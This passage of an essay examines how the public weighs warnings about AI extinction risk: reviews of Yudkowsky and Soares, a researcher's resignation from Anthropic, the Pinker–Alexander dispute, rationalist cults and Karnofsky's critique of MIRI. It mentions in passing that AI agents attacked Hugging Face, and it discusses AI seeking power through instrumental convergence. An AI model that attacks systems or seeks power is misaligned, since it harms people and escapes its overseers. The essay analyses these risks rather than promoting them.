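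The objection to certainty has more substance. Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%. Kraus, who thought the main questions were open, called such confidence premature, but added that it was also too early for sceptics to declare victory. Reason's reviewer noted that the authors described their conclusion as an "easy call", and thought readers should doubt their judgement because they dismissed alternatives so easily. A writer who is right can reasonably be blunt, but someone who claims 99.5% needs an argument with almost no gaps, and these reviewers had found several.

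The religious language is harder to interpret. Watkins called the rationalist subculture and its offshoots "an often racist cult". Konstantinou wondered whether critics were right to call Yudkowsky a "techno-cult leader". Ball used "cult" only for the followers of an activist known as Ziz, whom police and prosecutors have linked to several deaths.

All three of these reviewers also mentioned the authors' schooling or expertise, and none of the six who left it out used such language seriously. If the two things were unrelated, a pattern that neat would turn up by chance about once in 30 times:

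1 / 30 = (ways to choose 3 reviews from those 4) / (ways to choose 3 reviews from all 10) = 4 / 120

Without Ball, who was writing about a splinter group, the figure rises to about one in eight. This could mean that people who notice missing credentials are quicker to see a cult, but it could also reflect the kind of article each person wrote. Watkins, Ball and Konstantinou all told Yudkowsky's life story, which gave them reason to mention both his schooling and his followers. The Argument's reviewer had less reason to mention either, having refused to write a profile on the grounds that the only question that mattered was whether the book was right.

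### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly" and that they were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence.

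*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026) reported Coxon's argument. He thought the safety work at both companies could not withstand the commercial pressure around it, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision for everyone. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

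Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied in public the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He wrote that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A layperson has good reason to take that last admission seriously, because it reflects badly on Hubinger's own work and his employer's. His view on extinction deserves less weight as a second opinion, because he worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and his agreement with the main worry of MIRI's founder is therefore not independent evidence in Goldman's sense.

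The posts spread quickly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published two days after the resignation, put the audience at 100 million people. By 13 September, the thread had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read all seven posts, let alone believed them. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though he published a plan to keep building.

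paddo also compared the thread with an earlier resignation, and the comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks credentials explain its reach. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left in 2024 with a public complaint about safety. He was more senior than Coxon and better known in the field, but Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views, which puts Leike's at about 6 million. Something other than the messenger's qualifications must account for most of that difference. Coxon's message was starker, and the public had seen two more years of progress in AI.

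### From qualifications to affiliation

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had known Yudkowsky as a teenager, at first took the story at face value. He changed his mind after he and his son looked into Coxon's past. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel freely grants that Coxon is "the real thing technically". Coxon won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied mathematics at Cambridge, and Goertzel says he would probably hire him if Coxon weren't a "doomer".

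Goertzel objected that Coxon had been worried about AI long before he worked at an AI company. In 2021 Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a self-described "college of political technology" in London that has reportedly accepted grants from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to a research group's reading of a foundation's filings, he received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, which funds much of the effective altruist movement. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is now "online gossip". An organisation in the same movement has long advised talented young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel concluded that Coxon had done this and had then timed his resignation for maximum effect.

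The timing is a guess, but Goertzel's main point has some merit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the companies are reckless. A researcher with no previous opinion would resign in alarm 20% of the time if they are reckless and 2% of the time if they aren't. His resignation should raise the listener's belief to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%. For a researcher who was already worried when he arrived, those rates might be 40% and 20%, so his resignation should raise it only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. The second resignation is still evidence, and its strength depends on what he saw at work, which Goertzel does not discuss. People who stay at AI companies have also usually formed an opinion before they arrive, and they have shares to protect.

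Two days after the resignation, Newport wrote about "multiple Anthropic employees" who had said that AI could kill billions of people. He did not name Coxon. He first argued on technical grounds that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that making language models larger will not be enough. The companies expect their models to design better models until one is superintelligent, which he dismissed as an idea that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The idea's age doesn't make it wrong, and Newport gave no detailed reason why models could not do this.

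Newport then turned from the claim to the people who made it. He blamed the companies' recklessness on "ideological commitments to superintelligence" and decided that their staff were "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably", even though these were some of the best-qualified people in the industry. Oddly, he ended up agreeing with Coxon that the companies were behaving irresponsibly and that somebody outside them should step in.

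Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, was the most open about how a layperson chooses whom to believe. He wrote in the site's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that he lacked "the qualifications or foundational knowledge" to give definite answers on AI. He tried instead to find people who were knowledgeable and acting in good faith, as Hardwig and Goldman would have advised. He had learned from the Wall Street Journal that Coxon spent his formative years among rationalists in London, and he kept noticing how many people who feared extinction belonged to the same overlapping movements.

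Marshall could not assess what rationalists believe about AI, so he assessed their other beliefs. He looked at longtermism, a strand of effective altruism that gives great weight to people who may live centuries or even millions of years from now, and found much of it absurd. This lowered his trust in their warnings about AI. His method is reasonable, because a novice who catches an expert talking nonsense about a subject the novice understands has learned something about the expert. But someone with strange views about the far future can still describe accurately what goes on in an AI company. Marshall recognized this limit himself, writing, "But we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", where ERL is his abbreviation for effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism.

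Critics had already judged Yudkowsky and Soares, who lack good credentials, by their affiliations too. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* calls their book "a clumsily written piece of propaganda" for a group of futurist ideologies whose adherents look forward to replacing humanity with a new species. The reviewer also criticized the book's contents, complaining that its title omits that Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligence soon but would welcome it later if somebody could make it safe.

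Coxon also faced the opposite suspicion, that talk of extinction serves the companies. The standfirst of Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the danger as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's theory that activists had infiltrated the industry to slow it down. Both theories allow a reader to set the warning aside without examining it.

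In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026), Scott Alexander answered the charge about the industry by citing a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander added that the heads of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in some cases before the industry existed.

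Alexander's appeal to credentials suits the question of whether experts mean what they say, though it may look strange coming from a rationalist. The opinions of experts with nothing to sell are the right evidence on that question, but they are much weaker evidence that the experts are correct. His point about the companies' leaders shows that they did not invent their fears to sell products, but people can believe something sincerely and still find it useful.

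### Two warnings that differ in many ways

The book's reviewers seldom objected to a lack of credentials, so there is little reason to think that Coxon's credentials made his critics look for a different objection. The two warnings also differed in too many other ways for anyone to isolate the effect of qualifications.

The most obvious difference is money. Coxon reportedly left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have become his to keep, and few people would give up that much for a claim they didn't believe. Yudkowsky and Soares were selling a book about the danger, so they face the same suspicion that a professor with a book to sell would. A self-taught programmer who gave up a fortune might escape that suspicion.

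Coxon could also report what he had seen. Employees are well placed to make claims like his, that two companies were behaving irresponsibly, and newspaper readers are used to weighing them. A reader can accept his claim without any theory of how a superintelligence would think. However, he saw Anthropic only briefly. Goertzel says Coxon had moved there only that summer, and that reports of his time there range from six weeks to four months.

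His timing was also better. When the book came out in September 2025, readers mostly had to imagine an AI attacking real targets. By the following September, agents had attacked Hugging Face, and newspapers had spent the summer reporting on AI incidents. A warning from Yudkowsky that week might have reached more people than the book had.

The warnings also differed in content. Yudkowsky and Soares say that death is nearly certain and want a worldwide ban on the research, enforced if necessary by bombing data centres. Coxon accused two companies of taking a terrible gamble, and his former colleague Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A reader who finds an estimate of 99.5% absurd may find "more than 10%" plausible, regardless of who says it.

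The form of the two warnings also affected how people responded. Reviewers are expected to comment on the prose of a 272-page, $30 book, and much of the hostility to this one concerned its parables, its sentences and its three chapters of science fiction. Nobody reviews the style of seven posts on X, and Coxon's thread was too short to include parables or chapters of fiction.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

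Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, who quarreled in the autumn of 2026, differ in general prestige, but neither is a machine learning researcher. Pinker is a professor of psychology at Harvard. Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced him as a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a two-time Pulitzer finalist and the author of a dozen books, including *Rationality*. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes a blog. Someone who went by general prestige would side with Pinker, while someone who looked for expertise in AI would have no reason to prefer either, though a psychologist's training does bear on what intelligence is.

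The dispute began with social media posts by Pinker that Alexander took to be personal attacks on people worried about AI. Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that live debates are confrontational and do not help anyone find the truth. He apologised for any unintended offence, denied attacking anyone personally, and listed his reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. He accepted that AI has real dangers but thought that "doomerism" could make matters worse.

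**Personal standing.** Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that this had never been his purpose. He joked that he had proposed a debate because Californian law did not allow him to propose a duel. He was serious, however, in calling Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and said he would answer the arguments only "out of obligation". Alexander is one of the best-known writers in the community behind the argument norm, yet here he criticised Pinker's conduct before addressing his arguments. He would presumably reply that the norm forbids using someone's character to refute his claims, but allows a writer to complain about bad behaviour and then deal with the claims separately. That is consistent, but a reader who has just been told that one side is dishonourable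 will find it harder to weigh that side's reasons fairly.

Pinker's long reply to Alexander on 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), covers intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality, and distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Hollis Robbins (2026) summed up the exchange in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in Ayn Rand's voice. In Robbins's account, Alexander fears a machine "significantly smarter than humans", with goals that its builders never intended. Pinker says that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir, so calling a machine more intelligent does not tell anyone what it could do. This is close to Understanding AI's objection that intelligence alone does not bring power. Shermer's programme with Pinker raised the related question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. The argument on Alexander's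 side does not depend on such a desire, because instrumental convergence could lead a machine to seek power only as a means to other goals.

**Track record.** Alexander puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 25% to 30%. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker has a good case, because nobody has a record of correctly forecasting extinctions, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's short-term accuracy did not predict their views on extinction. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, does have a record on more ordinary forecasts, but it covers only the early and least disputed part of that scenario. Pinker has no comparable record on AI. Avoiding numbers also doesn't free him from making an estimate, since anyone who says the danger is too small to justify drastic measures has made one and only left out the figure that others could check it against.

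Robbins thought Alexander and Pinker agreed about more than they admitted. Both think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it, and oppose banning it. Alexander is therefore closer on policy to Pinker than to Yudkowsky, who wants a ban. A reader who sorted writers by movement, as Marshall did, would have grouped him with Yudkowsky.

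## The charge that the community is a cult

The wider rationalist community lacks the rules and punishments of a cult, but a few small groups in or near it were much more like cults, and prosecutors have linked one of them to several killings. Judging arguments without regard to credentials probably helped some of these groups go wrong, but the groups that stayed healthy did the same, so the habit can't explain the difference.

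### Four features of a cult

People often use "cult" as a loose insult. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, guessed that they have five to ten traits in mind. An extreme cult might have all of them, but a group with three or four starts to seem "cult-y", and people don't always distinguish the two. The traits include strongly held beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society and a charismatic leader whom people look to for wisdom, so a group can be called a cult for holding unpopular opinions and admiring someone.

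Sociologists who study such groups mean something narrower, and many avoid the word altogether. Janja Lalich, a sociologist who had once belonged to a tightly controlled Marxist party in California, set out her criteria in *Bounded Choice* (2004). She compared that party with Heaven's Gate, a religious group that ended in a mass suicide in 1997, and described four features that they shared:

- charismatic authority, a strong emotional bond that gives a leader the right to direct followers
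- a transcendent belief system, which explains past, present and future, offers a path to salvation and requires members to transform themselves
- systems of control, meaning rules and the punishments for breaking them
- systems of influence, meaning the example and pressure by which members teach one another how to think and behave

In Lalich's account, these features reinforce one another until members consider only the choices that make sense inside the group, and leaving becomes almost unthinkable. Many ordinary organisations have some of these features. An army has strict rules, and a start-up may have a revered founder and a mission to change the world. Lalich also worked from two extreme cases, so her criteria are more useful for explaining how a cult holds its members than for deciding borderline cases.

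### The community as a whole

Yudkowsky's standing is the main evidence of charismatic authority. Gregory Lewis's complaint that rationalists defer to a few leaders of their own also supports the charge. In a 2022 essay listing reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still the one who had to write such a list, and that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that". A reader who partly agreed with him still found the social dynamic "cult-like". But Yudkowsky had also written that he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, which a leader guarding his position would be unlikely to do.

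He also runs very little of the community. Ozy Brennan reports in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that he kept his distance from its group houses and from the organisation that now hosts LessWrong. According to Brennan, he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. He has a large influence on what members believe, but he doesn't seem to use it to direct their lives.

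Lalich's second criterion, the belief system, fits better. Brennan thinks the Sequences implicitly promise readers that they can learn an art of thinking, solve all their problems with it, and join a small elite that will shape humanity's future. Several of Brennan's interviewees said these essays supply the raw material for a cult. The prediction that AI will either kill everyone or transform the world also resembles a religious account of the last days.

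However, members disagree about how that story will end. Yudkowsky is almost certain of doom, while Scott Alexander thinks AI probably won't kill everyone. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their average estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from too little technical safety research was about 30%. The respondents were professionals rather than ordinary LessWrong readers, and the most worried may have been the most likely to answer. Even so, that estimate is lower than one would expect from members of a doomsday sect. Members do share the belief that the danger deserves a great deal of attention, and that may be enough to make them seem like a sect to someone who finds that belief absurd.

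The community has rituals too. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong contributor, started Secular Solstice in New York in 2011, and rationalists in several cities now hold one each December. People sing together and listen to speeches about science, human history and the dangers ahead. The organisers gradually darken the room, often by putting out candles, then bring back the light with more hopeful songs. An outsider could easily mistake it for a church service. Such rituals can strengthen commitment to a cause, so they count as influence in Lalich's sense, but so do school assemblies, and attending a solstice is voluntary.

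Shared reading is a stronger influence. An early visitor to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) noticed that people there were generally expected to have read most of the Sequences, and thought this could count towards cultishness. But the visitor also found "a whole lot of disagreement" among them. There is plenty of public disagreement too. LessWrong published Lewis's attack on the community's arrogance, the rationalist Clara Collier panned Yudkowsky's latest book, and in 2023 the head of LessWrong wrote a post about how rationalists "sometimes turn crazy" that drew more than a hundred comments. Lalich's theory predicts that a cult would punish such criticism. In this community, it often earns the critic a good reputation, although most of the critics still accept the community's way of arguing.

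The evidence for systems of control is weakest. The community has no vows, membership list or central body that can expel people, although a website or workshop can ban them. Anyone can leave by no longer turning up, but this is much harder for someone whose job, flat and friends all come from the community than for someone who reads LessWrong in the evening. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many troubled groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same group, depending partly on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave.

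### Small groups that went wrong

Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to rationalist or nearby groups, along with others who knew the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Because of these ties, people who often distrust journalists spoke openly, but Brennan also had reasons to be kind to the community. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups apparently did no harm.

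Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, is the best-documented case in the article after the Zizians. Its staff tried to build a complete theory of psychology, called Connection Theory. They practised "charting", which meant drawing diagrams of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and "belief reporting", in which a person firmly resolved to tell the truth and then announced what he "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with his partner might report that he didn't love her, and then break up with her because the method had supposedly revealed it.

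When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but many became convinced that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Eventually even deciding whose turn it was to collect the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about demons and magic. Existing quarrels merged with these beliefs, and the organisation split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

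Leverage had strong systems of influence. Researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and the organisation provided their meals and transport, helped them in mental health crises and handled their mail. Its research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the more sensible groups couldn't correct the rest. But the interviewees didn't blame a charismatic leader. Brennan writes that in the worst groups "everyone was a victim and everyone was a perpetrator". Leverage could evidently hurt people without fitting all of Lalich's criteria.

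Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took part of its worldview from a role-playing game about magicians. One interviewee thought its worst harm came from teaching that people always act from hidden selfish motives, and needed a long time to trust others again. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job for years until the camp put him in charge of a dozen people, and he found he was good at it. A bad group can also help its members, which gives them more to lose by leaving.

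Other groups asked for just as much commitment and turned out well. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, recruited talented young people. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and out of work. On tired mornings he told himself that the "lightcone", rationalist jargon for the future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He recovered, and now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. Former residents remembered once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok, getting a first programming job and helping someone immigrate.

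The troubled groups gave Brennan very different answers about daily life. One person described tense ten-hour conversations about whether taking the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. Brennan concludes that groups stayed healthy when they worked on something that could visibly succeed or fail, and got into trouble when they mostly analysed one another. Leverage's research groups are useful to compare because they belonged to the same organisation. Those with practical projects, such as developing a cryptocurrency, were generally healthier than those that spent ten hours at a time on Connection Theory. The Center for Applied Rationality also worked on psychology, but it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

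These accounts can't show that rationalists form harmful groups unusually often. If half a dozen groups had 20 members each, they would involve 120 people, which is 2.4% of a community of 5,000 but 0.24% of a community of 50,000. There is no agreed figure for the community's size or for the corresponding rate among other young people in the Bay Area. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anybody else, and that people find their failures more interesting.

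### The Zizians

The most notorious group, the Zizians, takes its name from Ziz LaSota, a former LessWrong reader whom the authorities describe as its leader. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report from early 2026, links the group's members to six violent deaths since 2022. The dead are a landlord in California, a member's parents in Pennsylvania, a border agent in Vermont, and two Zizians. Seven members were then in jail in three states, awaiting trial. In June, prosecutors brought murder charges over the Pennsylvania deaths, according to another Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

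The charges are still accusations. The Justice Department's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont*, a 2025 press release, includes the standard warning that an indictment "is merely an allegation". LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

That denial is hard to test against Lalich's criteria. Brennan found no former members to interview, and people who joined tended to cut themselves off from their friends, so little is known about any rules or punishments. Such isolation is itself a common sign of a high-control group. But one man facing a murder charge seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog, which makes direct control of his daily life unlikely.

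Brennan thinks the group's ideas mattered more than any manipulation. Its members had argued for years, seriously and coherently, for an unusual version of decision theory in which a person should always escalate when threatened. The idea has a respectable core. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and will lose $500 if the victim fights back. If the victim gives in with probability *p*, the threat is profitable on average only when

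100*p* > 500(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 5/6, or about 83%. Someone known to resist more than a sixth of the time is therefore not worth threatening.

This reasoning holds only if the person making the threat knows the victim's policy, believes it and can gain by backing down. A police officer making a traffic stop usually meets none of these conditions, so escalating deters nobody and may get people killed. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner workings is speculative, and the courts have not yet established what happened in each case. If the account is right, though, the members acted on a piece of theory in situations that did not meet its narrow conditions.

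Newspaper coverage is mostly simpler. *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) introduces the Zizians as a group whose single shared mission is "thwarting the rise of artificial intelligence". The Associated Press also lists veganism, animal rights and gender identity among their causes. Fenton's (2026) November article, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, was more careful, but the headline still put "cult" beside the group's name. Someone who first hears of rationalists from such a story has reason to be wary of the next rationalist who warns about AI, whatever that person's training.

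The community had fallen out with the group years before most of the deaths. The Center for Applied Rationality stopped inviting LaSota to its events after staff raised concerns, and in 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest against one of its retreats. A rationalist then published an anonymous warning that coined the name "Zizians" and called the group a cult. The wider community can fairly say that it saw a danger and spoke up, but it can't deny a connection to the group, since the members met there and found many of their ideas there.

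### Yudkowsky's warnings about cults

Yudkowsky had expected this sort of trouble. In December 2007, more than a year before he launched LessWrong, he published *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. The essay begins with a news report that Wikipedia's top administrators had a secret mailing list and had become obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky calls it correspondence bias to suppose that only people with totalitarian leanings would want to organise the world's knowledge. This bias is the tendency to explain behaviour by people's characters when their situation explains it just as well.

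He thought that people naturally favour their own side, so any group with a cause will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. Neither a good cause nor a devotion to reason prevents this. He compared the effort to running an air conditioner in hot weather. The house warms up unless the machine keeps running, and a sign on the door saying that the house is cold won't help.

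In *Cultish Countercultishness*, later that month, Yudkowsky wrote about people who anxiously ask whether their group is a cult. Such a person reads online that cults deprive members of sleep, notices that his own group doesn't, and relaxes. Yudkowsky compared this to deciding that an animal without fur can't be a cat. He thought people looking for reassurance wouldn't examine the question with real curiosity. His point also applies to Lalich's list, because a Leverage researcher could have checked off "no charismatic leader" and gone back to a harmful ten-hour session.

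The essays gave members a vocabulary for criticising the founder, and they are evidence that he did not want a cult, but much weaker evidence that he prevented one. LaSota was an avid reader of LessWrong, and people at Leverage moved in the same circles, so many of those involved had probably come across his warnings. LessWrong commenters have joked about learning to resist a guru from the founder's own required reading.

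### How the argument norm could make a group look like a cult

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that many rationalists think society's ordinary ways of deciding what is true, including trust in scientific experts, are very bad. They conclude that they should work things out for themselves, and some of them aren't good enough at it. A person can be right that the experts have made a mistake and still make a worse one. To an outsider who relies on credentials, someone who dismisses a whole profession and offers his own theory looks much like a sect member who believes he has found the truth.

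The private vocabulary adds to this impression. Brennan had to explain "lightcone" in a footnote for readers outside the community. Such terms let people who know the same essays state an argument quickly, which helps where everyone is supposed to judge arguments. But newcomers have to learn the terms from the community before they can assess its claims, and by then they have absorbed many of its assumptions. Physicists have more jargon than rationalists, but students can learn it at thousands of universities from teachers who don't all admire the same author.

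Rationalists also praise "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it, and "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even by unusual or rule-breaking means. Brennan credits these habits with some successes, including early and correct views about COVID-19. They are dangerous when the reasoning is long. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has only a 60% chance:

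0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With twenty steps, the figure falls to 36%. A person who finds every step convincing can easily forget how much doubt has built up. Brennan therefore advises putting less trust in long, abstract chains of reasoning, especially when they end in permission to hurt people or in the claim that nothing else matters. Brennan also suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", things one shouldn't do even with a very good argument for them.

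But the argument norm lets people disregard a speaker's status only in exchange for checking the argument, and the troubled groups seem to have dropped the checking. A group that ignores outside experts and doesn't check its own ideas has no way to catch its mistakes. A little checking would have been enough to reject the theory that demons travel between minds through facial expressions. Brennan thinks that acting on unusual ideas is most dangerous when people defer to someone who seems to have thought hard instead of following reasoning they understand themselves.

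### Other explanations

A message that the world is ending could produce much of the same behaviour without any special view of credentials. People who believe humanity is about to die out find it hard to care about becoming a nurse or a novelist. Most people can't get a job in AI safety, so some attach themselves to any project that might help. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that the high stakes give every action great meaning, which makes people feel important and also makes them obsess over whether they are bad. He thought a dispute about the dishes and a gunfight with the police could come to seem about equally serious. Religious groups that expect the apocalypse have put their members under similar pressure while teaching them to obey authority, the opposite of what rationalists teach.

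Communal living and money matter too. Bay Area rents push young people into shared houses, and Leverage acted as landlord, employer and something close to a therapist. A few large donors also fund much of the work on AI risk, so a researcher who offends colleagues may worry about the next grant. These pressures don't depend on how the community judges arguments, and could also arise in a remote mining town with one employer.

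The people who join may also differ from those who don't. In 1972 the sociologist Colin Campbell used the term "cultic milieu" for the loose world of people drawn to ideas that mainstream society rejects, in which small cults constantly form and dissolve. Brennan has suggested elsewhere that rationalists come from such a milieu, and that they distrust authority, want to work things out for themselves and enjoy knowing what others don't. If so, the same temperament might lead them both to the argument norm and to strange groups, and the norm might have much less effect than it appears to. Brennan also found that many members of the troubled groups were ill, traumatised, poor or estranged from their families, and had few other places to go.

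Comparisons between groups suggest that valuing arguments over credentials is not the main cause of cult-like behavior. Benton House, the Center for Applied Rationality and Leverage all grew up around people who held that value, but they turned out very differently. They differed in how isolated their members were and whether they worked on anything that could be tested against reality. Academic philosophers also pride themselves on following arguments, and few people call philosophy departments cults, although philosophers have degrees and usually have lives outside the department. Credentials don't dispel the suspicion either. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, his critics granted that he was technically able but objected to the movement he came from.

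The norm may still do some harm by making people easier to isolate. A physicist who starts to believe in demons will probably hear from colleagues whose opinion he respects, but a rationalist who has learned to discount outside opinion is easier to cut off, and his friends may take the outsiders' alarm as one more sign that ordinary people can't think. Most of the harm would then come from the isolation itself.

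### Why a community that rejects authority has a dominant founder

Taylor's explanation is that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". They can hardly avoid outsourcing some of it. The physicists John Hardwig described could not check all of one another's work, and most LessWrong readers are no better able to check every claim about how AI systems learn. Someone who no longer relies on degrees and job titles still needs some way to decide whom to believe, and reputation within the community is the obvious substitute.

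Yudkowsky was well placed to acquire that reputation because he wrote most of the arguments that brought the early members in. Students in the exam experiment rated a speaker with strong arguments as better qualified. In the same way, a reader who finds dozens of Yudkowsky's essays convincing may start to trust him on questions where she hasn't checked the reasoning. She can sincerely say that she judges arguments and not people, since her trust began with arguments, but an outsider sees only that she believes a man without a degree over many professors.

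Some followers also want more leadership than Yudkowsky wants to give. Brennan thinks that people drawn in by the Sequences often hope for a trustworthy authority who will change how they think and then give them a part in saving humanity. They find a community of ordinary people whose techniques are no better than an introductory statistics course and a good self-help workbook. Most adjust, but the disappointed ones may look for someone who promises more. Yudkowsky isn't interested in directing their lives, which leaves that role open to others.

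Brennan advises such people to check for themselves any claim that everyone around them seems to believe, or to ask someone outside their circle of friends whom nobody in the group introduced to them. Alvin Goldman would approve of ruling out people the group introduced, because a friend of the group may have got the belief from the same person they did.

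## How self-taught writers have tried to gain a hearing

Self-taught writers on AI risk have tried to win over strangers by publishing research, borrowing the authority of famous people, arguing before live audiences, and appealing directly to the public and politicians. Research brought MIRI money but little scientific standing. Famous signatures probably did more to make extinction by AI a respectable subject, although they came with no argument. A talk at Harvard persuaded many newcomers to raise their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts. Direct appeals have probably reached the largest audiences, but it is hard to tell what those audiences thought of them.

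### Karnofsky's critique

By 2012, people kept asking GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, to evaluate the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), posted on LessWrong, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He wrote that its argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps, but for a long time he had assumed he understood the subject too poorly for his doubts to matter. He changed his mind after many discussions with the institute's supporters and with well-informed people who did not support it, and now thought nobody could dismiss his objections as a layman's misunderstandings.

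Karnofsky had therefore stopped deferring and started judging the argument himself, as the argument norm allows anyone to do who is able. He relied mostly on his own opinion that he was able, though he had some help from reviewers of a draft, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

The institute hoped to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals that suited humanity. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had written a safety argument for its AI that it believed was airtight, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

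Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that recommends actions, as Google Maps recommends a route that the driver can ignore. A much more powerful AI could also be a tool, but the institute assumed it would be an "agent" that carries out actions itself. Karnofsky thought tools should be the "default picture" of advanced AI, since practically all existing software worked that way.

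Karnofsky then judged the institute's people, which he said he couldn't avoid because the institute was not repeating something that had worked before. He thought that if it argued such enormous claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement by either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and he suspected that both disagreed. He was also bothered by a 2009 theft that had cost the institute $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

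His most pointed complaint was that the institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe they reasoned better than other people, though he knew of no good evidence that they did. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the essayist can play. Commercial success, prestigious awards or clear innovations would have impressed him more. He thought the belief did harm because members tended to conclude that outsiders who rejected the institute's arguments were less rational, which left members with less reason to improve those arguments.

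### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser also conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, but said it hadn't tried very hard to get them. If so, the lack of endorsements was weak evidence against its arguments, because eminent people who haven't been asked for their opinion will mostly stay silent whether an argument is good or bad.

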